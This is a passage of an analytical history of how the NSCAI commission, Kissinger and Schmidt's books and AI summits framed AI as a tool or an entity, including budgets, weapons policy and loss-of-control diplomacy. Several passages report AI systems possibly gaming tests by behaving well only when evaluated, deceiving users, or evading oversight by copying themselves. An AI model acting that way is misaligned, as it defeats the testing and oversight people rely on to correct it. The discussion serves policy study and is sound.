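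The commissioners repeatedly call AI a tool, including "the most powerful tools in generations", and the danger they describe is that somebody else will have better ones. Some of their sentences resemble the entity framing grammatically, because AI is the subject. The summary concludes, echoing Edison again but without naming him, that "AI is going to reorganize the world" and "America must lead the charge." Elsewhere, AI is "expanding the window of vulnerability" and "deepening the threat" of cyberattack. But the attackers in the summary are Chinese, Russian or criminal, and the remedies are money, talent, chips and faster purchasing.

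The definition of AI that Congress wrote for the commission, reproduced in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, covers systems that learn from experience, systems that work "without significant human oversight", and software agents that pursue goals by planning and acting. This definition would have allowed the commission to discuss what such agents could do by themselves, but the report has no chapter on the subject.

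### What the commission wanted to buy

The commissioners wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI throughout their work by 2025. They called for a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House under the vice president, an academy to train civilian technologists for government, easier immigration for skilled people, and a chip industry at least two generations ahead of China's. To keep that lead, they asked for export controls, coordinated with allies, on the equipment that makes advanced chips. Schmidt and Work wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They compared the cost to that of the interstate highways, on which President Eisenhower and Congress spent $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in today's money.

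MeriTalk put the total at more than $200 billion between 2022 and 2032. The sums below come from NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix that lists the cost of the proposals by chapter. The figure for chips is the sum of six lines in the table.

| Purpose | Recommended sum |
|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | $2 billion in 2022, doubling yearly to $32 billion in 2026 |
| Military AI research | $8 billion a year |
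| Chip factories and chip research | $34 billion in total |
| Science and technology education | $8.2 billion, once |
| Technology for the intelligence agencies | $1 billion a year to 2032 |
| Task force against foreign influence operations | $30 million a year |
| AI testbeds at the standards agency | $25 million a year |
| Officials responsible for "responsible AI" | $21.5 million a year |
| Independent testing centres | $1.2 million a year |

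The chapter on whether AI systems can be trusted accounts for one budget line, $21.5 million for staff, and no money is set aside specifically for safety research. Military and civilian AI research together would get $10 billion in the first year, more than 450 times as much as the staff line. If the testbeds and testing centres are also counted as safety spending, the ratio falls to about 210 to one.

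The comparison is limited because the commissioners also asked the government to direct more of its research spending towards AI security and robustness, without saying how much more. Part of the $10 billion could have gone there. The ratio therefore reflects only the amounts the commissioners were willing to specify, not what agencies would have spent.

The pattern is similar by page count. According to the January draft's table of contents, the chapter on trust is four pages long and the chapter on autonomous weapons is nine. Seven chapters on the technology competition, from overall strategy to alliances, total 47 pages, excluding the final chapter on related technologies. The final report also has an appendix on responsible development, which is not included in a count of chapters.

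Congress argued little about the proposed spending. Federal Budget IQ (2021) noted that nobody at a joint House hearing on 12 March asked directly about the overall sums. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with about $52 billion for semiconductors, and that October the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Both steps match the commission's advice, but a chip shortage was stopping car factories at the time, and many others were asking for the same things. But the academy and the White House council were never created, and funding for civilian AI research stayed far below $32 billion a year.

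### Machines that fail, and machines that think

NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the summary of chapter 7, says that current systems are often brittle at the limits of their abilities, and that those limits are hard to know in advance. Attackers can fool the systems, and people sometimes trust them too much or too little. The summary also says that the Pentagon's existing testing methods are inadequate and that AI needs "an entirely new type" of testing. The commissioners recommend research that would let users see why a system gives a particular answer, and designs in which one component checks another and limits the damage when something goes wrong.

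Much of this would also help with alignment, and some of it anticipates what safety researchers ask for now. But the commissioners' reason for it is that if AI systems do not work as designed, leaders will not adopt them and "Congress will not fund them". A commander therefore has to decide how much confidence in the machine is enough. That question suits a target-recognition program, but it is less useful for a system that performs better in tests than in use, because the confidence comes from the tests. The failures the chapter describes are errors, bias and enemy interference, which better testing could in principle find.

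The January draft has one paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The commissioners describe AGI as a goal of some researchers, expect it to have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security, and judge that breakthroughs are "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They say the United States should not shy away from working to achieve it. They do not mention that such a system might act against its owner's wishes.

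Two pages earlier in the same chapter, the commissioners say that AI is difficult to forecast, and that five years before, few people would have predicted programs that write almost like humans. They might have applied this caution to their own forecast of "decades away," which was a fairly common view among researchers in 2021, though some people running AI companies disagreed. National security commissions normally plan for events before they are likely, and this one had already spent many pages on a Chinese lead that had not yet happened.

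The commission had also received a comment in October 2020 from three groups with other priorities: the Future of Life Institute (2020), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They asked it to weigh military advantage against arms races, accidents and unintended escalation, and to design institutions that could adapt when forecasts turned out wrong. The commission discussed escalation at length in its chapter on weapons, and accidents to some extent, but gave much less attention to the limits of forecasting.

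### Weapons and the nuclear exception

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* opposes a global ban on autonomous weapons. The commissioners argue that well-tested weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human authorises their use, and that the Pentagon's procedures, including Directive 3000.09, are good enough to ensure this. They find "little evidence" that rivals have equivalent procedures, but concede that Russia and China keep such information secret. They say that once a person has authorised an attack, a machine may carry out the later steps alone. The number of steps depends on the setting, so a weapon that stays in a changing city for a long time needs fresh authorisation more often than one deep under the sea.

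The commissioners gave three reasons against a treaty. The weakest was that states had not agreed on a definition, since the chapter itself praises the directive for its "important definitions". Verification is a much harder problem. To check whether a weapon is autonomous, foreign inspectors would need to read its code at short notice, and no army will let them, because whoever reads the code may learn how to defeat the weapon. Finally, the commissioners expected Russian and Chinese promises to be "empty ones", so a ban would bind only the countries that keep their word. Just Security objected that the commission should have examined more closely how unpredictable weapons would affect civilians, because the user of such a weapon does not choose the specific target.

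The commissioners made an exception for nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise their use, and to press Russia and China to say the same. They admitted that nobody could verify such a promise, but thought it might still reduce tensions, because a country that believes its rivals have not automated their launch systems has less reason to automate its own. This reasoning is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with their argument against a weapons treaty, which they rejected because it could not be verified. The most likely explanation is that the pledge would take nothing away from the United States, which already required the president's authorisation for nuclear use, while a ban would have taken away weapons it meant to build.

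Human control over the use of nuclear weapons was among the commission's more successful proposals. The Biden administration committed to it in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, and Xi Jinping joined Biden in affirming it in the Lima statement two years later. Neither the proposal nor the Lima statement ruled out using AI in early warning. In a footnote, NSCAI says that AI should help with early warning and with combining data from different sensors, partly to weed out false alarms.

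The commissioners proposed a regular dialogue with China on how AI might make a crisis worse, and research on verification for future treaties. They also proposed safety features to stop unauthorised people from using autonomous weapons, and said the United States might share these features with Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* identified escalation as the one area where the commissioners' report expressed concern about rapid adoption. Horowitz had just published a report on confidence-building measures with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, as Scharre mentioned on a panel that CNAS (2021) transcribed that week. Someone can see AI as an enabler and still think that armies are likely to alarm each other by using it.

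### The critics of the race

The idea of an AI arms race had critics well before the commission reported. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that the language of a race could do damage even if nobody was racing, because it makes consultation look like delay and cooperation look like weakness. If governments did race, developers would cut corners on safety. If one of them won, it might hold a dangerous amount of power, or the losers might fight to prevent that. Haste makes any technology less safe, so the danger of cutting corners applies whether AI is framed as a tool or an entity, though the stakes are higher if the AI can act by itself.

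A case from American history supports them. In the late 1950s politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By the autumn of 1961 American intelligence had established that the United States had more missiles, but the country had already begun to build more and continued to do so.

Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of military technology, objected to the term "arms race" in *The Frame Problem* (2019). An arms race is a contest between rivals over weapons, while AI is a large set of techniques that firms and universities in many countries use for mostly peaceful ends. She wrote that states do compete over AI, but in many areas at once, and that calling all of this an arms race risks turning peaceful competition violent. Both Roff and Horowitz, who made the similar point that AI is not a weapon, treated AI as a tool,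 and neither needed to suppose that it would ever want anything. The commissioners could have replied that they had written about a technology competition, not an arms race, and that they opposed cutting ties with Chinese researchers. Headline writers did not keep that distinction, as in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*. The article also reported that senior policy-makers in both parties were reading the commission's report with admiration.

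Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, doubted that China was about to overtake the United States. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), he scored countries on chips, data, research and talent, and commercial activity, and gave China about half the American total. His more basic objection was to how people defined leadership. In *Engines of Power* (2021), he and Allan Dafoe took the comparison with electricity seriously, which the commission's summary did not. They argued that general-purpose technologies change armies slowly and broadly, and benefit the countries whose civilian industry has absorbed them. In later work, Ding used the rise of American industry after 1870 as an example. Germany led in the new field of chemicals, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through its whole economy, and pulled ahead.

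If Ding is right, being first to a breakthrough matters less than the commission supposed, and its proposals on training and immigration mattered more than its framing of AI as a race. The history he draws on could be a poor guide to AI, though, if AI systems learn to do engineers' work themselves. Earlier technologies spread slowly because skilled people were scarce, and such systems might ease that shortage.

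The commission answered such objections by arguing that delay is also dangerous, and probably more so. It argued that a person cannot react in time to a swarm of drones or a cyberattack that runs at machine speed, so facing an AI-equipped enemy without AI is "an invitation to disaster". The January draft adds that delay would "push all of the risk onto the next generation", who might have to fight a modern enemy with old tools. The commissioners also quoted the basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry", and wrote that military AI needs caution and rigorous testing.

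This answer is strong for missile defence and network security, and none of the critics really refutes it. It is much weaker as an argument for leading in AI generally. A navy whose enemy has fast missiles needs automated defences, but that does not mean its country must reach every advance first, or that China's progress in medical AI is a threat. The answer also depends on the better system doing what its owner wants, which developers have less time to check in a race. The harm the draft identifies from haste is that Americans might "lose confidence in the benefits AI could confer".

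## Henry Kissinger and the idea of a non-human intelligence, 2018 to 2024

Two months before Congress created the commission, Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, published *How the Enlightenment Ends* (Kissinger, 2018), an essay in The Atlantic that gave a very different account of AI. He admitted that he had no technical knowledge of the field and traced his interest to a conference talk he had nearly skipped. He later said that Eric Schmidt had stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* (Bove, 2023) places the talk at the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, a private forum for European and American elites, though Kissinger's own chronology points to 2015.

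Kissinger heard a speaker describe a program that had improved at the board game Go by playing against itself and would soon challenge the world's champions. He wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. He wrote that ordinary automation deals with means, whereas AI "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives".

That is wrong about AlphaGo, his own example. Its makers set its objective, which was to win, and the program found surprising ways to do so. Kissinger says as much a few paragraphs later, when he writes that AI knows only one purpose. Near the end, he says that such machines do not really think, but memorise and compute. The essay therefore describes AI as choosing its own ends, as having a single fixed end, and as being just a very fast calculator.

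His three worries were more careful. One was that AI might produce unintended results. He thought machines were more likely to misread instructions for lack of context than to turn on their creators, and that small deviations might "cascade into catastrophic departures". This is close to Wiener's warning of 1960 and to what researchers now call misalignment. Kissinger's example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to produce racist messages soon after its 2016 release. Tay is a poor example because users deliberately fed it abuse, so the case was at least partly one of misuse. He also doubted that programmers could fix the problem by telling a machine to be "ethical" or "reasonable", since whole academic disciplines have failed to agree on what those words mean.

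Kissinger also feared that AI would change how people think even when it did what they wanted. His example was Go, which people had played partly to learn something about life, while AI played only to win. Finally, he feared that AI might reach correct conclusions without being able to explain them, leaving people in a world they could no longer interpret. None of these fears depends on AI having a will of its own.

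Kissinger asked for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers on AI, and complained that governments were more likely to study its uses in security and intelligence than its effect on the human condition. Congress did create an AI commission in August 2018, but its subject was national security.

### From essay to book

In August 2019 The Atlantic published *The Metamorphosis*, which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT. The three withdrew Kissinger's boldest claim, writing that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals" and that it was inappropriate to ascribe human qualities to it. They instead compared AI to the oracle at Delphi, whose cryptic messages people had to interpret.

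The essay also argued that AI could undermine the basis of nuclear arms control. Arms control had depended on each side disclosing what it had, but if AI devises weapons and tactics in secret simulations, a country benefits from its enemy's ignorance of them and would lose that advantage by disclosing them. The essay called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and warned that anyone who tried to halt it would cede the future to bolder people. It also listed, but did not develop, some ideas Kissinger and his co-authors had discussed that resemble alignment research, including auditing AI systems, correcting them when they imitate human values badly, and building simulations in which the systems could practise applying words like "ethical".

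That November Kissinger spoke at the national security commission's conference. Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter Human Consciousness* reported that he criticised developers there for not thinking through the implications of their work. According to The Sociable, he recalled giving a speech at Google at Schmidt's invitation, which he opened by telling the audience "I consider Google a threat to civilization as I understand it".

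*The Age of AI*, the book the three published in November 2021, made the argument at greater length. Gardels quotes its main recommendations in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*. Rival leaders should talk regularly, and nuclear states should review how they protect command and early-warning systems from cyberattacks. The major AI powers should try to stop the most destructive uses from spreading, by force if necessary. Above all, they should agree on ways to gain time in a crisis, so that people make the irrevocable decisions at a human pace.

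*The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, published in the Wall Street Journal that month, recommended "shaping AI with human values" as a middle course between deferring to AI and resisting it. It also called for a government commission of thinkers from many fields. Schmidt's own government commission on AI had published its final report eight months earlier, so the request amounts to an admission that the report had not dealt with Kissinger's questions.

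### ChatGPT and Genesis

*ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, another Wall Street Journal essay, discussed a machine that readers could try for themselves. Published in February 2023, it argued that AI increases human knowledge without increasing human understanding. Kissinger and his co-authors asked the chatbot for six references on Kissinger's views of technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the other five were convincing but made up.

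The essay treats AI sometimes as an entity and sometimes as a tool. It asks "What if an element of malice emerges in the AI?" but doesn't answer. It also calls on people to reassert their humanity "by ensuring that machines remain objects". It gives alignment one clause, in a list of what trust in AI requires, but spends a paragraph suggesting that machines may alter reality itself, because in quantum theory observation fixes the state of things. This misuses the physics, because any measuring instrument can play that role and an intelligent one has no special power.

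Kissinger told CBS in May 2023 that he was trying to call attention to the importance of the change, as he had once done for nuclear weapons. That autumn, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published an article proposing AI arms control talks with China. He died in November, aged 100. His last book, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft, appeared a year later.

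Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) give their clearest statement of the entity framing in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an extract published in *Foreign Affairs*. They expect some stability to last while the major actors are still human, even if AI advises them. But they say AI might become "a practically independent political, diplomatic, and military set of entities", in which case something unknown would replace the balance of power.

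Most of *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is nonetheless about states. It describes a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other. Whoever first obtained superintelligence might want to stop anyone else from obtaining it, would assume that rivals were thinking the same, and could sabotage their programmes with something like Stuxnet, the computer worm thought to have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Fearing this, leaders would put "speed and secrecy over safety". Superintelligent AI appears here mainly as a prize and a weapon for human leaders who fear one another.

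### Does opacity undermine deterrence?

Over these six years, Kissinger and his co-authors developed one argument about security. They held that strategy depends on understanding how an opponent reasons, but AI reaches its results in ways people cannot follow. In their view, once opponents rely on AI, deterrence and diplomacy lose the understanding they have always depended on.

The claim about routes requires only that AI be opaque, and how a system finds an answer is more often opaque than the answer itself. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Schmidt praised halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers had found with AI, and Kissinger objected that the researchers did not know why it worked. But the paper that announced halicin included experiments on its mechanism, which indicated that it disrupts the proton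 gradient bacteria use to produce energy. Chess masters have also studied the games of AlphaZero, a self-taught program that all these authors admired, and copied some of its ideas. People can often explain a machine's discovery afterwards, but the claim is strongest in a missile crisis, when they may not have time to do so.

Opacity also has two senses in these texts. A system can be opaque because its owner cannot explain it, or because a rival cannot see it. The best historical example, in the *Genesis* extract, is of the second kind and involves ordinary secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on atomic fission, and correctly inferred that the United States was building a bomb. Kissinger's remark that nuclear weapons were large and could be counted is also about what a rival can see. The same contrast would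 hold between nuclear weapons and conventional software that its programmers understood perfectly.

The newer problem is that a government may not understand its own AI weapons. *The Age of AI*, as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, warns that even a power wielding such a weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is" or what it will do in a given situation. A government cannot disclose what it does not know, so its promises about the weapon are less reliable, even when they are honest. This problem, too, can arise without the machine having any aims.

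Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an attack would bring it more harm than gain. *The Age of AI* argues that most strategy has assumed a human adversary whose calculations fit a recognisable framework, whereas an AI that flies an aircraft or scans for targets "follows its own logic". But governments have often misread human adversaries. In September 1962 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, when it was already doing so. Kissinger himself tried to benefit from being hard to read in October 1969, when he and Nixon secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces, hoping to make Moscow think that the president might do anything over Vietnam.

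Deterrence depends on the opponent understanding that an attack would bring ruin, and caring about that. It can't depend on following the opponent's reasoning in detail, because it survived both episodes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that states are less likely to build AI into their nuclear systems in dangerous ways if they are confident in their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could still retaliate. Such weapons, including missiles on submarines, deter a president even if the president's advisers use software that nobody can explain.

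An AI adviser whose reasoning leaders cannot follow could still do harm. Herodotus tells how King Croesus of Lydia asked the oracle at Delphi whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire. The danger grows if leaders trust the AI, or if events move so fast that they merely approve what it proposes. But AI may also help them understand their opponents. Sticher, in *War and peace in the age of AI*, expects it to eventually leave decision-makers better informed, despite current concern about disinformation.

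The argument becomes much stronger if the AI itself decides. The *Genesis* extract raises the question of what would prompt restraint in a machine with no sense of pain, and describes a hypothetical chess program that plays on to the last pawn because nobody told it how a game ends. Threats of ruin would not work on such a system. The machine would not need to be malicious or to have developed its own aims. A badly chosen goal would be enough, and so would a simple automatic trigger like Kahn's Doomsday Machine, because deterrence loses its premise once people have handed over the decision.

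Only the claim about a "set of entities" depends on AI having aims of its own, which would give governments a new party to bargain with or deter. That claim is also the least detailed. Most of the argument about strategy would hold for an inscrutable tool.

### Schmidt's two descriptions

Schmidt was describing AI to Congress in the same years. In August 2019, the month *The Metamorphosis* was published, the commission's staff circulated a draft of the commission's beliefs. In emails published by EPIC (2021), someone, apparently Schmidt, asked the commission to be definitive about new algorithms that would make AI less fragile and less costly. That October, he was overseeing both the commission and a Pentagon advisory board on innovation, according to VentureBeat's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns against overregulation of AI* (2019).

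He used both framings in a single answer at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2021. He predicted that in about fifteen years computers would "begin to set their own objective function" (the score a system tries to maximise, normally chosen by programmers) and people would no longer be the most intelligent beings around. He concluded that, for national security, "you'd want to make sure that our country gets there first", since another country might use such a system against the United States.

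The two halves are consistent only if the system obeys its owner. Schmidt's example was a computer told to work on physics that decides for itself to study dark matter. A government scientist has that much freedom and still works for the government. If setting an objective means only this, a race makes sense, provided that alignment works. But he also asked whether people would rebel against the new intelligence, fight it or invent a religion for it, which would be odd questions to ask about a loyal scientist. If the machine chooses its own ultimate goals, the country that wins the race will have a system it doesn't control. Schmidt did not say which kind of freedom he meant, and he left out alignment, even though the value of winning depends on it.

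He understood the problem well enough. Later in the discussion he said that social media companies had told their systems to maximise engagement and the systems had learned to promote outrage. In another example, a computer correctly calculates that winning a war requires letting the enemy sink an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people aboard, a choice he thought almost no human would make.

Schmidt's timelines also changed with the setting. In January 2021 his commission wrote in a draft that breakthroughs in general intelligence were "decades away". Eleven months later he personally estimated that machines would think as well as people in about fifteen years. The commission may have chosen its cautious phrase as a compromise, but a national security body whose chairman expected a non-human intellect by the late 2030s might have discussed the prospect in more than one paragraph.

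The two descriptions served different purposes. The commission had to tell Congress what to buy, and the prospect of a rival with better tools justified spending. The books were for general readers, and describing AI as a new kind of mind supported their case for involving philosophers and talking to Beijing. The commission's and the books' recommendations still overlapped a good deal. The commissioners also wanted human control over nuclear weapons and a dialogue with China, and neither they nor the three authors wanted to slow AI down. When the interviewer asked Schmidt whether anyone was building a global structure to manage the two countries' AI, he recommended his commission's report.

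Schmidt did not move from one framing to the other over time. Shortly before *Genesis* came out, he and Mark Milley, the top American military officer until 2023, described AI as equipment that Ukraine's drones use to avoid obstacles and pick out targets (Milley and Schmidt 2024, *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*).

Kissinger was less interested in the race. He told the same audience that a technological edge is not decisive if you can't explain to yourself what it is for. He also gave a better account of misalignment than Schmidt. If a machine shared your objective but interpreted the means slightly differently, he said, after five years there might be a very big gap between what you wanted and what it was doing.

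### The reception

Strategists mostly reviewed *The Age of AI* respectfully. Joseph Nye, the Harvard scholar of power, called it fascinating in Project Syndicate (Nye, 2021). In *Book Review*, published by the Army War College, Glenn (2023) thought readers who knew AI would find little new in the book but that its implications for national security deserved consideration.

AI researchers showed less public interest. In June 2018 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment group at Berkeley, linked to the first Atlantic essay in one sentence (CHAI, 2018).

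The most useful criticism came from Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), he complained that the worries of the 2018 essay were missing from the book, and that the book expected societies to adapt to AI instead of the reverse. This was somewhat unfair, since the book also called for shaping AI with human values. But he also found a serious flaw in its proposal to license AI systems after testing their proficiency. Volkswagen had built cars that recognised emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. Rotenberg expected that a sophisticated AI could do the same, in which case a licence would certify only that the system can pass the test.

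Doug Henwood wrote in The Nation that Kissinger and his co-authors had accepted the claims of AI's promoters as fact. He pointed to driverless cars, which were always said to be about to arrive, and quoted the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti, who wrote that the language model GPT-3 was as intelligent and conscious "as an old typewriter". The doubts about what AI could do have held up poorly. The point about consciousness did not contradict Kissinger and his co-authors, since Schmidt had said that they took no position on it. Henwood also quoted the computer scientist Jonathan Bennett, who feared that people would hand over important reasoning to machines that could not do it. Kissinger's deepest concern was similar, but he expected the machines to be good enough that people would find it hard to resist handing over their reasoning.

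Even Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), which shares the fears expressed in *Genesis*, calls the book "frustratingly abstract and vague" and says it is hard to tell whether *Genesis* treats human extinction as worse than the end of democracy. The book does ask whether people will become more like machines or machines more like people, and calls answering this "our first and most necessary task". This is roughly the alignment question applied to a whole civilisation, but an engineer could not do much with it.

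The charge fits the earlier works too. Bengio and colleagues named ability, tendency and opportunity as the three conditions for active loss of control. Kissinger and his co-authors wrote at length about ability and touched on opportunity when they warned against automated weapons. They wrote little about how training gives a system one tendency rather than another, which alignment researchers study. Bayesian Investor still thought *Genesis* somewhat important because it cites, without criticism, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence, and because some political and military leaders would take the subject more seriously from Kissinger.

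## Loss of control on the agenda of summits and the United Nations, from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and government officials soon began listening to AI researchers as they had listened to Kissinger because of his reputation. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had met those three executives a few days earlier, and in June he announced a summit on AI safety for the autumn.

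Diplomats could still hold different views of the danger, because "extinction" could result from people using AI to design a pathogen or from people losing control of an AI system. Over the next three years, governments usually mentioned both causes together but were much vaguer about loss of control.

### The Security Council in July 2023

Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2023 and convened the Council's first debate on AI. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, spoke about disinformation, deterrence and the "reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction". He did not mention loss of control, although his government was about to host a summit on it. He came closest when he asked that AI be "safe and predictable by design". The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, treated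 AI as a tool throughout. He worried that governments would use it to censor or repress people, and he promoted the political declaration on military AI that Washington had launched in The Hague.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, went further than either of them. He called AI a double-edged sword whose effects depend on how people use and regulate it, a very pure form of the tool framing. But he also wanted to keep it "from running away from us like a wild horse" and to ensure that people can "press the pause button at critical moments". In the same speech he attacked countries that form "exclusive small clubs" and obstruct the technological development of others, a complaint that fits American export controls. Limits on runaway systems would have fallen first on the American companies in the lead, so China had little to lose by raising this concern in 2023.

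Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council should discuss AI. He had asked a chatbot whether AI threatens international peace, and he read out its answer, which listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He then called the general connection between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and said that AI agreed with him, although the answer he had read out contradicted him. He blamed the "unscrupulous champions of AI" in the West and opposed any supranational oversight body.

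Countries without a leading AI company spoke most openly about losing control of AI. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that certain models had shown capabilities that "surpass the understanding and control of their creators". He proposed a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI poses an existential risk. Ecuador's delegate was the only speaker to name the alignment problem, which he described as ensuring that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". This definition is loose, since a discovery can serve its owner and still destroy a city. Earlier in his speech he had called AI a tool like any other technology.

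The two invited experts disagreed about what AI is. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the Council to think of it as "a type of human labour that can be bought and sold" rather than as a technology. He compared its developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion, and urged governments to learn to test systems themselves, because companies otherwise know more than the officials who regulate them. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed with Margaryan about what machines lack. He described current systems as information-processing tools with no real understanding, and objected to chatbots that write "I think" when there is no "I" in them. Yet he said that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. He argued that nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people, and that finding one may take decades.

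Brazil's delegate, who opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, warned his colleagues not to "overly securitize the topic". He preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. The meeting ended without a decision, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, used it to announce an advisory board on AI. The UN's own programme later came from that board.

### The Bletchley Declaration

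Sunak was blunter than his foreign secretary. A week before the summit, he said in a speech that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity might lose control of AI completely. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed its declaration (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, 2023).

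*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with the benefits of AI and then turns to its risks in areas of daily life such as housing, employment and justice. The signatories list fairness, bias, privacy and several other concerns, and call them all "critically important". They come to the "frontier" only afterwards, and use the term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day.

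The signatories say that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the only mention of "alignment" in the declaration. "Issues of control" leaves open who might lose control of what, so an official who regards alignment as a matter of reliability could sign the declaration as easily as one who expects a system to resist being switched off. The signatories attribute both risks to people's incomplete understanding of what these models can do. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where a person with bad intentions is the more obvious danger. They also foresee "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which again gives equal weight to misuse and loss of control.

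The clauses on action are much weaker, and no government promises to test a model, limit one or report an accident. The governments say developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, but only "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The governments "resolve" to cooperate, support a network of scientific research and meet again in 2024. They also agree to build a shared understanding of the evidence and to develop policies at home, "recognising our approaches may differ".

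The text is still worth taking seriously, because American and Chinese officials had endorsed a sentence about alignment six years after Putin's remark about ruling the world. But they could probably agree on it because it was ambiguous and required nothing of them. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release, and that arrangement led to actual work.

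### Institutes, promises and a survey

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes at the time of the summit. The British one grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up that spring with £100 million. Its job was to evaluate advanced models, carry out safety research and share its findings. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff, some of them from the leading laboratories. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was also meant to evaluate the most advanced models, as Privacy Laws & Business noted. Congress gave it $10 million for its first year, less than half of what the National Security Commission on AI had wanted NIST to spend each year on AI testbeds alone.

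Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model. The American one signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that autumn the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's model Claude.

Such testing is useful for alignment, but an evaluator can find that a model will help with a cyberattack, or that it deceives its user under certain conditions, and still not know how to train a model that won't. The Americans hired Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training models with human feedback, to lead their safety work, but their staff was so small that it had time for little besides tests and guidelines. The British institute published Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, in May 2024. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with money from companies and foreign partners as well.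 The fund was probably the most direct help for alignment research to come out of the Bletchley summit, almost two years after it was held. By then both governments had taken the word "safety" out of their institutes' names.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the main American laboratories and a Chinese one, Zhipu, promised more than any government had. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define in advance the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Most had published something by the February 2025 deadline. The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has crossed it. The promises gave the companies a reason to study dangerous behaviour in their models but did not require them to spend anything on preventing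 it.

Ministers in Seoul also made Bletchley's vague wording more specific. They wrote that severe risks could arise from a model's ability or propensity to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This wording presents the system as an actor, and "propensity" is close to what Bengio and colleagues later called a tendency. China attended but did not sign. It may have objected to the wording, or to signing a text that came from a group of mostly US allies. Both explanations fit what Zhang had told the Security Council.

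The summits also produced a scientific survey, the first *International AI Safety Report*, published on 29 January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who contributed. They agreed that AI systems at the time could not yet cause a loss of control, but disagreed widely about the next several years. The report was useful for alignment, though it funded no research, because officials who had signed a declaration mentioning "issues of control" could now look up what those issues were and which experiments supported them.

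### The UN and the countries left out

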